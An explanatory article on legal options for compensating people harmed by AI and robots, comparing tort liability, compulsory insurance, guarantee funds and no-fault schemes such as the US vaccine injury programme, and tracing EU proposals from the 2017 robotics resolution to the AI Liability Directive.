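# No-fault compensation funds and compulsory insurance for harm caused by AI and robots

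## How insurance, guarantee funds and no-fault programmes pay the injured

Compulsory liability insurance and compensation funds are meant to pay injured people who would get money late or not at all through an ordinary lawsuit. Most countries require car insurance, and the United States has run a fund for vaccine injuries since 1988. Since the 2010s, legislators and legal scholars have proposed similar arrangements for people injured by artificial intelligence (AI) or robots. The proposals use similar terms, but some would guarantee payment only to people who already have a legal claim against somebody, while others would pay whether or not anybody is liable.

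### One injury, five routes to payment

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her hip. Its logs show that it detected her and kept moving, and nobody can explain why. One company operates the robot as part of a fleet, a second built it, and a third wrote the software that recognises obstacles. The pedestrian has hospital bills and loses four months' wages.

Her default route is tort law, under which an injured person sues whoever caused the injury for money. Tort law mostly works by *fault liability*, which means she has to prove that she suffered damage, that a particular defendant was careless or meant to hurt her, and that this conduct caused the damage. The broken hip is easy to prove, but carelessness is harder because she would have to show something like a skipped brake inspection or an untested software release. If she succeeds, the careless company pays out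 of its own money or any insurance it happens to have. If that company is the maker and it is bankrupt, she has to share what is left with its other creditors and may collect very little. If everybody took reasonable care, she bears the whole loss.

Under *strict liability*, an injured person does not need to prove carelessness. The liable party, typically the keeper of a dangerous thing or the manufacturer of a product, must pay for the harm it causes however careful they were. The injured person must still find that party and prove causation, and in a claim against a manufacturer under EU product liability law, must also prove that the product was defective. Strict liability does not help them collect from a defendant with no assets.

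People who want new rules for AI argue that it makes both fault liability and strict liability harder to apply, for three reasons. First, AI systems are opaque. A modern system's behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical settings adjusted during training, so there may be no faulty line of code for an expert witness to identify. Second, several companies may be involved. The maker can blame the obstacle software, the software company a dirty camera, and the fleet operator last week's update, and the pedestrian has to sort this out with evidence held on their servers. Third, AI can behave in ways nobody foresaw. Carelessness means failing to guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have anticipated, so if the robot did something unforeseeable, her fault claim fails even with perfect evidence.

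Strict liability removes the problem of unforeseen behaviour, at least where the law makes the operator pay for whatever the robot does. It does less about the other two. If her only claim is against a manufacturer, she has to prove a defect in a system that nobody can explain, and she may have to work out which manufacturer's component had it. (The robot is an easy case in one respect: nobody doubts that it broke her hip. With an AI system that suggests a diagnosis or ranks loan applicants, it may be unclear whether the system caused the harm at all.)

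*Compulsory liability insurance* is a legal duty to hold a policy that pays the victims of the policyholder's activity. The pedestrian must still prove that a defendant is liable under whichever liability rule applies, but an insurer then pays her, up to the limit of the policy. If the maker is bankrupt, this helps her only if the policy covers the maker's liability. If the law required the maker to insure itself, the insurer pays in its place. If the law put that duty on the fleet operator instead, and only the maker is liable, the operator's policy pays her nothing.

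Insurance also has gaps. The operator may have ignored the duty to insure, the robot may have rolled away before anyone read its serial number, or the insurer may have failed. A *guarantee fund* fills such gaps by paying victims when the liable person is unknown, uninsured or insolvent. Insurers usually finance the fund and pass the cost to their customers. The fund pays the pedestrian only if she can show that somebody owes her compensation. If she can show that the bankrupt maker does, a fund whose rules cover insolvent makers will pay her.

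A *no-fault fund* pays for a defined kind of injury whether or not anyone was at fault. In this case, she would have to prove that a robot of a covered type hit and injured her, but she would not have to choose among the three companies or explain why the robot kept rolling. The money usually comes from a levy already collected from the industry, so the maker's bankruptcy would not stop her from being paid. In exchange, such schemes often cap awards and restrict lawsuits.

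### Motor insurance and the German guarantee fund

The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for a robot fund drew on motor insurance, which combines compulsory cover with a guarantee fund. EU law requires motor vehicles to have liability insurance and each member state to have a body that pays the victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles. In Germany that body is Verkehrsopferhilfe (roughly, "help for traffic victims"), an association that motor insurers founded in 1963. It has been the country's statutory compensation fund since 1 January 1966, according to its page *Insolvency*.

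Under Germany's compulsory insurance act, the *Gesetz über die Pflichtversicherung für Kraftfahrzeughalter*, in the text that Verkehrsopferhilfe published in 2023, people can claim from the guarantee fund if they have a claim for injury or property damage against a vehicle's keeper, owner or driver, and the vehicle either cannot be identified or lacks the compulsory insurance. The fund therefore pays compensation that someone else already owes. Parliament revised the act in 2024, so the section numbers may have changed.

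If a car hits the pedestrian instead of a robot and the driver flees, she claims against the fund. If she and the fund disagree, she normally has to go to an arbitration board before she can sue. Under Verkehrsopferhilfe's *Verordnung über den Entschädigungsfonds* (2023), the board charges no costs and must give written reasons for its final decision, and she may go to court anyway three months after applying to it.

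The revised EU motor insurance directive also requires compensation when a motor insurer becomes insolvent. A government bill in the Bundestag assigned this task to Verkehrsopferhilfe, which has run a separate "insolvency fund" since 10 July 2024.

These arrangements build on a liability rule that favours victims. German law generally holds the keeper of a car liable without proof of carelessness, so a pedestrian hit by a car rarely lacks a claim. If a legislature copied the insurance and the fund for AI but kept fault liability, the woman with the unexplained robot would be little better off, because she would still have to prove carelessness.

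### The US vaccine programme

The no-fault fund that writers on AI most often take as a model is the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) over alleged severe neurological injuries. Some makers left the market and the rest raised their prices sharply, according to *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* by the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute that defends the programme. Officials feared shortages and the return of the diseases. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created the programme both to pay injured people and to keep manufacturers in business.

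An excise tax on manufacturers funds the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), puts the tax at 75 cents for each dose of a covered vaccine. American Action Forum is more specific, putting it at 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents, which would make it $2.25 for a vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The tax goes into a trust fund that pays awards and lawyers.

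A man who develops Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a flu shot, for example, files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services rather than the manufacturer. Medical reviewers at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme, examine his records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government. A special master, an officer of the US Court of Federal Claims who works much as a judge does, decides the case. The statute allows only eight special masters nationwide.

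He has to show that the vaccine caused his illness, but not that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. The programme's main device for settling causation is the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists, for each covered vaccine, certain injuries and the period within which symptoms must begin. It includes Guillain-Barré syndrome after a seasonal flu vaccine. If his symptoms began within the period and his case meets the table's definitions, the law presumes that the vaccine caused his illness unless the government proves that something else was the more likely cause. He could still claim in the same programme for an injury outside the table, but he would have to prove causation himself. The courts ask for a medical theory connecting vaccine and injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between the two.

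An award covers medical care, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, but not punitive damages. The estate of someone who died receives $250,000. The fund pays reasonable lawyers' fees even for a losing petition, if the petitioner brought it in good faith and on a reasonable basis. Lawyers may not charge their clients anything more.

The Act protects manufacturers in stages. Nobody may sue a maker or a vaccinator for more than $1,000 before going through the programme. After judgment, the petitioner can either accept it and give up the right to sue over the same injury, or reject it, forgo the money and go to court. If the special master has not decided within 240 days, the petitioner may withdraw the petition and sue. Even in court, the Act generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* confirmed that manufacturers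 have significant protection against design-defect claims. Petitioners do use the 240-day exit. KFF Health News reported in *Autism Council Stacked With Panelists Who Question Vaccine Safety* (2026) that allies of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., routinely move cases out of the programme to sue drugmakers.

### What the programme has paid

By 1 August 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The programme had decided 26,670 of them, compensated 13,310 of those (49.9%) and paid about $5.6 billion in total. A decision takes two to three years on average, although Congress intended the scheme to be a quick alternative to litigation.

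Although decided petitions split evenly overall, the share that ended in compensation was much higher in later years. From 2006 to 2024, after flu vaccines joined the programme, it was 74% (11,050 of 14,970). Since the programme began, petitioners have won about 86% of decided flu cases but only 32% of decided DTP cases. The odds therefore depend heavily on the vaccine and the injury, and the overall success rate is a poor measure of how generous the programme is.

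A payment does not establish that a vaccine caused the injury. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that it did. In the 2006–2024 group, 6,506 cases ended in settlement, the government conceded 4,010, and special masters or judges ruled for the petitioner on the merits in only 534. A working no-fault scheme should probably look like this, though it means that some of the money goes to people whose injuries had another cause.

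The programme has not eliminated legal costs either. In fiscal year 2025 the fund paid about $143 million to petitioners and $64 million in legal fees and costs, which were nearly a third of its outlays. Over the life of the programme, the share is about 11%.

The backlog is chronic. The Congressional Research Service counted 1,301 new petitions in fiscal year 2025, 62% more than ten years earlier, and more than 3,400 pending at year's end, while the number of special masters remained at eight.

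A different US scheme shows how much the results of no-fault compensation depend on the details of the programme. COVID-19 vaccines fall outside the VICP, so claims over them go to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which HRSA runs without special masters. By 1 June 2026 that programme had received 14,760 claims and decided 8,004. It had found 149 people eligible, fewer than 2% of the decided claims, and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The health department only began preparing an injury table for COVID-19 vaccines in 2026, as Fierce Pharma reported in *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*.

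In late 2026 the VICP was still operating under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had spent years questioning vaccine safety. He had removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises on the programme, STAT reported in *RFK Jr. is moving to remake a little-known vaccine panel* (2026). In January his department also stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. A federal court suspended that change in March, and the government appealed.

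The dispute matters for compensation because coverage is tied to official recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) examines the example of flu vaccines. If the new schedule took effect, Kennedy might try to remove them from the table, though it is unclear whether the statute lets him. If he did, people injured by flu vaccines would have no claim on the fund and could sue the makers directly. The makers might still owe the tax, which only Congress can repeal. Flu vaccines account for three quarters of the compensated petitions from 2006 to 2024.

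There is also pressure to lengthen the table. Lawyers for petitioners have threatened to sue unless Kennedy adds injuries, and American Action Forum describes a petition for more than 300 conditions. In October 2026 the table still listed 14 injuries across 16 vaccine types and the court's injunction was still in force, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

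### What a levy on robots might cost

The arithmetic behind a levy is short. Here is a hypothetical case; none of the figures is an estimate of real robots. A country has 10 million robots. Each year there is one compensable injury for every 100,000 robots, the average award is 200,000 euros, and administration adds 10%. That gives 100 claims, 20 million euros in awards and 22 million euros in total cost, or 2.20 euros per robot per year. In general:

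levy per robot = injuries per robot × average award × (1 + administration rate)

The size of the fleet drops out, so a country need not know how many robots it will have in order to set the charge. It does need the injury rate. Suppose that rate could be ten times lower or ten times higher than the guess:

| Compensable injuries per year | Claims | Total cost | Levy per robot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
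| 1 per 1,000,000 robots | 10 | €2.2 million | €0.22 |
| 1 per 100,000 robots | 100 | €22 million | €2.20 |
| 1 per 10,000 robots | 1,000 | €220 million | €22.00 |

At 22 cents nobody would notice the levy. At 22 euros the makers of cheap household robots would certainly notice.

The other inputs matter less. Legal fees and costs in the VICP came to about 45% of awards in fiscal year 2025, and putting that in place of the 10% for administration raises the middle figure only to about 2.90 euros. (The VICP figure leaves out the special masters, the government's lawyers and the medical reviewers, whom Congress funds separately.)

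Vaccines are much easier to price. HRSA's counts for 2006 to 2024 work out at about two compensated petitions per million doses (HRSA rounds this to one). At the 2025 cost of roughly $199,000 per award, including lawyers' fees, that comes to about 40 cents a dose, below the 75-cent tax. A new robot fund would have no such record. The rate would also depend on which harms the law makes compensable, and officials can change that. In 2017, for example, the health secretary added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the vaccine table.

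A fund that plans for an average year can also run short in a bad one. Vaccine injuries mostly occur one at a time, whereas a single faulty update could reach every robot in a fleet overnight. If such an update injured 1,000 people in a year when the fund had planned for 100, the fund would owe 220 million euros but have collected only 22 million.

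## The European Parliament's 2017 resolution and the expert report of 2019

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission to propose a law on compensation for damage caused by robots, and included a levy on robots among the options. The resolution had no legal force of its own. The Commission could refuse to follow it but had to give reasons, according to the Parliament's press release on the vote, *Robots et intelligence artificielle* (2017).

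Parliament thought existing law would not adequately protect people like the pedestrian with the broken hip, because a robot that learns from its own experience may do things nobody could foresee, and because the 1985 Product Liability Directive, then in force, required proof of a defect. Parliament was mostly thinking of machines with bodies. Its proposed definition of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support", so it would cover a delivery robot but not a chatbot.

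Parliament's records give two different results for the vote on the resolution. The minutes (in their Polish edition, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017)) and the press release give 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The legislative observatory's page, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The minutes are almost certainly right. They list 451–138–20 as the result of a separate vote that day, on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a recital about who could be liable for a robot, so somebody probably copied the wrong line.

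### Insurance for the whole chain, with a fund behind it

In paragraph 57, Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, modelled on car insurance. Car insurance covers what drivers do wrong, but Parliament thought robot insurance should take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. A policy covering the operator, the maker and the software company would help the pedestrian because it would pay her whichever of them was liable, although she would still have to show that one of them was.

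Parliament did not settle whether producers or owners would have to buy the insurance. Paragraph 59(a) refers to either, and limits the requirement to cases "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots". In the annex, Parliament suggested a duty on producers without that qualification.

Paragraph 58 concerns a supplementary fund for damage "where no insurance cover exists", again by analogy with motor insurance. The quoted phrase could describe either a robot whose owner failed to insure it as required or an accident for which nobody is liable and no policy pays. The motor analogy favours the first, narrower reading, under which this is a guarantee fund.

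How much such a fund helps depends on the liability rule, which Parliament left open. Mady Delvaux's draft for Parliament's legal affairs committee, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), had made strict liability the rule. The adopted resolution instead asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person best able to minimise the risk rather than the person who was careless.

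Paragraph 59 lists further options for the fund, including limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contribute to it. Delvaux's draft limited only property claims, which could not exceed the amount in the fund. Suppose a robot with a €500,000 fund starts a fire that destroys goods worth €2 million and burns a visitor. Under the draft, the owner of the goods could recover at most €500,000, while the visitor's claim for her burns would have no limit. The adopted option omits this distinction, but Parliament probably still had it in mind, since in paragraph 52 it opposed restricting damages merely because a non-human agent caused the harm, except in cases of property damage.

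Parliament also asked the Commission to consider whether to create one general fund or a separate fund for each category of robot, and whether contributors should pay once, when a robot goes on the market, or periodically during its life. Parliament did not argue for any of these options. A general fund spreads the losses from a bad year over more contributors, but unless rates vary, manufacturers of harmless robots pay for dangerous ones. A one-off fee is already in the fund if the maker later goes bankrupt, while a periodic fee can be raised if the robots injure more people than expected. At the hypothetical levy of €2.20 a year, the maker of a robot that lasts eight years would pay a single fee of about €17.60, and if the injury rate were ten times higher than expected, the fund could not collect the shortfall.

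Finally, a public EU register would link each robot to its fund through an individual registration number. Anyone who came across the robot could look up the type of fund, its limit for property damage, and the names and functions of the contributors. That would have left the pedestrian with less to investigate, provided she or a bystander got the number.

In paragraph 59 of the resolution, Parliament only asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the options when assessing the impact of a future law. In the annex, which set out what that law should contain, it went further and wrote that compulsory insurance "should be established" and that a fund "should" supplement it. Parliament therefore recommended insurance and a fund for uninsured damage, but not limited liability, any particular structure for the fund, or legal status for robots.

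### The missing half of paragraph 59(b)

One of the options makes little sense as adopted. Parliament asked the Commission to consider ensuring that a fund "would not only serve the purpose of guaranteeing compensation" for uninsured damage. The sentence ends without a "but also". A reader could think Parliament was inviting the Commission to go beyond a guarantee fund and create a no-fault fund.

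The 2016 draft contains the missing second half of the "not only" clause. Compensation for uninsured damage would "in any case remain its primary goal", but the fund would also allow financial operations "in the interests of the robot". Delvaux gave as examples investments, donations, and payments to the robot for its services. The fund would thus also have served as an account for the robot. The minutes list no separate vote on this point, so the second half was probably cut in committee, with "not only" left in by mistake.

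In paragraph 59(f), the Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether the law should eventually treat at least the most advanced robots as "electronic persons", which would themselves owe compensation for the damage they cause. A robot would need a bank account only if it could owe money in this way. The draft had gone further and given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations". Some members tried to delete the option and lost by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions. The day before the vote, Delvaux told the plenary that there was no question of treating robots as human beings, as The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reported.

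An electronic person is better compared to a company, which is a legal person because that makes it convenient to sue and to contract with. If the delivery robot were an electronic person, the pedestrian could claim against it and leave the three companies to argue over how much each should contribute. She would be paid only if the robot had enough money or insurance to cover her claim.

### Would anyone sell the insurance?

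Insurers objected on the day of the vote. Nicolas Jeanmart of Insurance Europe, the European insurance federation, argued that compulsory cover works only when there are sufficient claims data, a high level of standardisation and plenty of insurance capacity, and that robotics had none of these. He said that insurers required to cover new risks without data would charge for the uncertainty, and that high premiums could keep new products off the market (EUbusiness, *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report*, 2017).

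Jeanmart objected to a "blanket" scheme, which describes the annex fairly but not paragraph 59(a), where Parliament had limited the idea to specific categories of robots. The objection still deserves some weight because it came from a trade association, which might be expected to welcome a law that forces people to buy its members' product.

Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, explain the economics behind it. An insurer pools many similar risks and needs to know how likely an accident is and how much it will cost. The *actuarially fair premium* is one multiplied by the other:

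fair premium = probability of a loss × size of the loss

The fair premium is €2 per robot per year under the earlier hypothetical figures of one injury a year per 100,000 robots and €200,000 per award. An insurer that cannot rule out an injury rate ten times higher may want closer to €20. Economists call this lack of information *insurer ambiguity*, and the resulting surcharge can raise the premium so high that nobody buys the cover.

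Uncertain law makes premiums hard to set, just as missing accident data does, because liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable. If only half the injured people could prove a claim, the fair premium would fall to €1. Faure and Li give the example of a restaurant robot that drops its plates on a customer, ruining her dress and burning her skin. If the software was badly designed, the developer is probably liable rather than the restaurant. If the restaurant ignored the instructions, it is probably liable. Until the law is clear about such cases, insurers can hardly price a policy for either the developer or the restaurant.

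Their conclusion is narrower than Parliament's annex and less negative than Jeanmart's statement. Legislators should require financial security only where an activity may cause serious damage and the liable party may be unable to pay, and the security need not be insurance. Shipowners cover oil pollution through mutual associations, and many hospitals share malpractice risks among themselves. Members of such a pool may know more about each other's risks than an outside insurer does, and can keep an eye on each other. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and paid from its own resources. (The last example works for BP. A robotics start-up with one product and a bank loan could not do the same.)

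Jeanmart also objected to the fund because of *moral hazard*: producers may take less care if they know that taxpayers or the whole industry will pay for accidents. Insurance has this problem too, since a fully insured company no longer bears the cost of its accidents. Insurers respond by charging more to customers with bad records. A fund could do the same through periodic contributions that rise after accidents, but not through a single flat fee at the point of sale.

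By 2025 some insurers were starting to sell cover for AI risks, while others were preparing to exclude them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared optional clauses that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026 to exclude harm caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for companies facing claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected.

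The economics would predict roughly this pattern, in which general insurers drop a risk they cannot price and specialists sell cover for it after examining the particular system. It does not show that compulsory cover for robots would fail, since the Verisk clauses concern generative AI and a delivery robot may not use any. But a legislature that required operators to hold liability insurance would have to specify that the policy covers harm done by the AI, and it would need enough insurers willing to write such a policy.

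### The expert group's answer

In 2018 the Commission asked the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts who were mostly law professors, how liability law should adapt to new technologies. The group published its conclusions in November 2019 as *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. The experts thought that national laws already gave victims at least basic protection, but that complex and unpredictable systems could leave some people without compensation they ought to get. They concentrated on fixing liability law, and the last of their 34 findings covered insurance and compensation funds.

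The experts mainly proposed strict liability for the *operator* of technology that may typically cause significant harm, for example in public spaces. The operator is the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. For the time being, the experts had in mind moving objects above a certain weight and speed, including delivery and cleaning robots in places where they could hit people. They did not think strict liability was generally suitable for smart-home appliances, or for surgical and industrial robots that stay in one place, because few people are exposed to those robots and other rules protect those people.

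A robot may have more than one operator. The fleet company decides where the delivery robot goes, so it is the *frontend operator*. A company that continuously updates the robot's software and provides essential remote support is a *backend operator*. The experts would hold the operator with more control over the risk strictly liable. They wanted legislators to name the liable operator in advance where possible, to avoid lawsuits over who had more control. For highly automated cars, for instance, it could be the provider that enters the vehicle in the national register. That provider would also buy the insurance and pass on the premiums in its fees.

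This would be a large improvement for the pedestrian. She could claim against the operator without proving carelessness or a defect, and the operator could try to recover the money from the maker. She would still have to prove that the robot caused her injury, but the experts also proposed help with evidence. If the robot should have kept logs and did not, or if the company refused her reasonable access to them, a court would presume whatever the missing data would have proved, unless the defendant showed otherwise. If several companies supplied parts of one technological unit, and she could show that some part had caused the damage in a way that triggers liability but not which part, she could claim the full amount from any of them.

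Under finding 33 of the 2019 expert report, compulsory insurance becomes more suitable as the potential harm becomes more frequent or severe, and as the operator becomes less likely to be able to pay. The experts wanted a careful analysis before any such duty was imposed. They shared the insurers' worry that requiring proof of insurance would keep a technology off the market if nobody would insure its unfamiliar risks. They suggested that legislators could cap liability or accept other financial guarantees, so Faure and Li's complaint that European policy documents consider only insurance does not quite apply to this report.

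The experts rejected electronic persons in finding 8. They argued that harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks that existing people or companies should answer for, and that where it cannot, giving those people or companies new duties is a better remedy than creating a new legal person. They also had a practical objection. If an autonomous car were liable for a crash instead of its operator, victims would get nothing unless somebody gave the car assets or paid its insurance premiums. If the assets were too small, victims would go after whoever benefits from the car. If they were large enough to pay what victims would have received anyway, the car's legal personality would make no practical difference.

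This argument is strong against electronic personality as a source of compensation, since a legal status does not create money. It is weaker against personality as a way of giving victims one obvious defendant. A legislature could require registration, minimum capital and insurance, much as it does for some companies, and the pedestrian would then know whom to sue. But a law that names one responsible operator and requires it to carry insurance achieves the same result more simply.

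### A guarantee fund with one no-fault exception

In Finding 34, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted a fund for victims who have a valid claim under the liability rules but "whose claims cannot be satisfied". This is a guarantee fund, because somebody must already owe the victim money. The group named the Motor Insurance Directive's article on unidentified and uninsured vehicles as the model. It saw no need for new kinds of funds if liability law worked properly.

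It is less clear whether the fund would pay the pedestrian if the maker were liable but bankrupt. The finding is broad enough to cover that case, but the explanation below it mentions only unidentified or uninsured technology.

In the same passage the experts made one no-fault suggestion, which concerned cybercrime. Hackers are hard to identify, so tort law often fails their victims. The experts thought it may be advisable to treat people who suffer serious personal injuries from cybercrime like victims of violent crime, whom EU countries already compensate under national schemes. If a hacker steered the delivery robot into the pedestrian, such a scheme could pay her even if nobody found the hacker. It would not cover injuries from an ordinary malfunction, however serious.

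The experts also misread Parliament slightly. They cited paragraph 59(b) in support of their guarantee fund, but paragraph 58 would have been the better citation, because the surviving words of 59(b) describe, if anything, a fund with additional purposes.

In 2021, legal scholars criticised the report for giving little detail on insurance and funds. They argued that compulsory insurance may fail where risks are hard to calculate or there are too few customers. In such cases, they argued, no-fault funds financed by taxes or combined with caps on liability might work better. Such funds could also help people with small claims, who would otherwise give up because a lawsuit would cost more than they could recover.

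The criticism is only partly right about insurance. The experts recognised that insurers might lack experience with a new risk or refuse to cover it, and suggested caps and other guarantees. In a footnote, they also raised the possibility of public-private arrangements for catastrophic losses, as with US nuclear plants. But they did not decide which technologies need compulsory cover, how much cover is needed, or how high a cap should be, so a legislator could not have drafted a law from finding 33.

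The critics have the better case on funds. The experts discuss them in less than a page and do not say who would contribute, how much the fund would pay or who would run it. Their design also leaves a gap where insurers will not cover a new kind of robot. The experts recommended a fund in areas where the law makes insurance compulsory, but they advise caution about making it compulsory in such a case, and without that requirement their reason for a fund disappears. The robot's victims would depend on whatever the operator could pay, or on some other guarantee if the law required one. A no-fault fund could compensate them because it does not need an insurer to cover the robot first, although whoever set the levy would face the same lack of data as insurers.

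## The 2020 insurance proposal, the AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The European Parliament returned to the subject in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The resolution asked the Commission to propose a regulation, which is an EU law that applies directly in every member state, and this time included draft articles. Members adopted the resolution on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. As in 2017, the Commission was free to refuse.

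### Strict liability and insurance for listed systems

The draft made the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable for harm the system caused, even if the system had acted autonomously. It excused the operator only if the victim was to blame or the harm resulted from *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event such as an earthquake.

For all other AI systems, the operator would be liable only for fault, but the court would presume fault. The operator could rebut this presumption by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed updates. Parliament's proposal would also make the operator pay for harm caused by a hacker who could not be traced or had no money, whereas the 2019 expert group had suggested public schemes for victims of cybercrime.

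A system was high-risk if it worked autonomously and had a significant potential to harm people at random, beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. Parliament contrasted people in a public square, who do not know they are exposed to a risk, with patients who have agreed to surgery. Strict liability would have applied only to high-risk systems listed in an annex, which Parliament left blank. A delivery robot on a pavement seems to fit the definition, but it is unclear whether it would have been listed. The draft also covered purely virtual systems, which the 2017 definition of a smart robot had excluded.

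If the list had included the robot that broke the pedestrian's hip, she could have claimed compensation from the fleet company without proving carelessness or a defect. The fleet company, as frontend operator, would have had to insure the robot's operation, and any backend operator would have had to insure its services. She could have recovered her hospital bills and four months of lost wages. The article on injuries does not mention pain and suffering.

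Parliament's proposal capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. Each cap applied to all the victims of one accident together. If an autonomous bus hit ten people and each lost €500,000, their losses would total €5 million, but the operator would owe only €2 million, or €200,000 per person.

A cap helps insurers by limiting what one accident can cost them. The proposed cap probably would not have limited the total cost of a faulty update that reached a whole fleet, because the draft applied it separately to each operation of each system. Parliament acknowledged the shortage of claims data and asked the Commission to work with insurers on affordable policies. It also said that uncertainty should not make premiums prohibitively high, a reasonable hope, but the statement gave insurers no reason to charge less.

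### What happened to the fund

In paragraph 25, Parliament rejected an EU compensation mechanism "funded with public money" as a way to fill gaps in insurance. The 2017 options had included a different kind of fund, which would have taken contributions from manufacturers, programmers, owners or users. In 2020 Parliament did not object to such a fund, but it no longer asked for one.

Traces of the idea remain in recital 22 of the draft, although a recital explains a law and does not create duties. Parliament wanted to encourage member states to set up temporary special funds for cases where the losses from one event far exceeded the caps. In the bus example, such a fund could have paid the missing €3 million. States could also set up funds for victims of a system that was uninsured because the Commission had not yet classified it as high-risk. This second kind could have come close to a no-fault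 fund, because the operator of an unlisted system might owe nothing, but the short recital leaves that open, along with who would pay into either kind of fund.

Parliament had become much more definite about liability and insurance since 2017, and had reduced the fund to an emergency measure for national governments. It also dropped the idea of electronic personhood, stating in paragraph 7 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

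### The Commission's alternative: easier proof

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, which are EU laws that each member state must write into its own law. One revised the Product Liability Directive. The other, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), would have kept national fault liability and would have changed only how claimants could prove their case.

The Commission had considered combining rules that make claims easier to prove with strict liability and compulsory insurance for particularly risky uses of AI. In its public consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported strict liability with insurance. Most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate. The Commission decided to start with only the rules on proof, partly because AI products that could endanger the general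 public were not yet widely available.

The directive would have helped claimants in two ways. Suppose the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI safety, classes the delivery robot as high-risk, and the maker's instructions allow it to run only on streets it has already mapped. The fleet company sent it down an unmapped street, where it hit the pedestrian. She does not know that the robot hadn't mapped the street, because the evidence is in the company's logs.

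She would first ask the company for the logs. If it refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing, as long as she presented enough facts to make a claim plausible. Her hospital records and a witness might be enough. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have to consider trade secrets. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a company delivering parcels by drone ignores the instructions for use.

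She could use the logs to prove that the fleet company had broken the instructions, which would establish fault. If the company defied a disclosure order after she had sued, the court would presume that breach unless the company disproved it.

The next and harder problem would be causation. Ordinarily she would have to show that using an unmapped street made the robot keep moving after it had detected her, but nobody can explain why it kept moving. Under the directive, the court would presume this link if it was reasonably likely in the circumstances. Recital 25 gives a nearly identical example, in which an operator breaks a duty to keep a system within a certain area and the harm happens outside it. The company could rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the robot also failed to stop for pedestrians on mapped streets. She would still have to prove that the robot broke her hip.

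If the fleet company had kept to the mapped streets and everyone else had taken reasonable care, the claimant would have received nothing. Disclosure would only have let her learn this sooner. Mindy Duffourc, a private law scholar, criticises the directive on this point in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. She argues that it left the definition of fault to national law, although the basic difficulty with an opaque system is finding a legally responsible person who was at fault.

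The directive would also have helped claimants in fewer cases than the example suggests. For systems that were not high-risk, claimants would have had no right to disclosure, and the court would have presumed causation only if proving it was excessively difficult. The directive would not have covered cases in which a person made the harmful decision after taking advice from an AI system, such as a doctor who follows a suggested diagnosis. The Commission thought that ordinary law could deal with these cases.

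The proposal contained neither compulsory insurance nor a fund. Article 5 would have required the Commission to report, five years after the deadline for national laws, on whether operators of certain systems needed insurance and whether they should face "no-fault liability". The Commission uses that term for strict liability, not for a no-fault fund, which the article did not mention. Member states would have had two years to write their laws, so the report could have come as late as seven years after the directive took effect.

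### A fund for those who still could not prove their case

In 2024 a legal scholar proposed a compensation fund in response to the Commission's two directives. She argued that making claims easier to prove would still leave some injured people without compensation. For example, a manufacturer can use the *development-risk defence*, which frees it from liability if the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could be important for systems that behave in unforeseen ways.

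Her fund would cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm caused by AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Property damage and financial loss would be left to tort law. Claimants would not have to prove a defect, because arguments about defects would delay payment. It would therefore be a no-fault fund, although she took ideas from several kinds of scheme, including the international fund for oil spills, which is financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea.

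Each system's *provider*, the company that develops it or markets it under its own name, would contribute to the fund. If the provider was outside the EU, the distributor would contribute instead. A committee would decide claims, with one member for simple cases and three for complicated ones, and a list of recognised injuries would speed up its work. Close relatives could claim after a death. She suggested that the fund might recover its money afterwards under tort law, so companies would keep a reason to prevent accidents.

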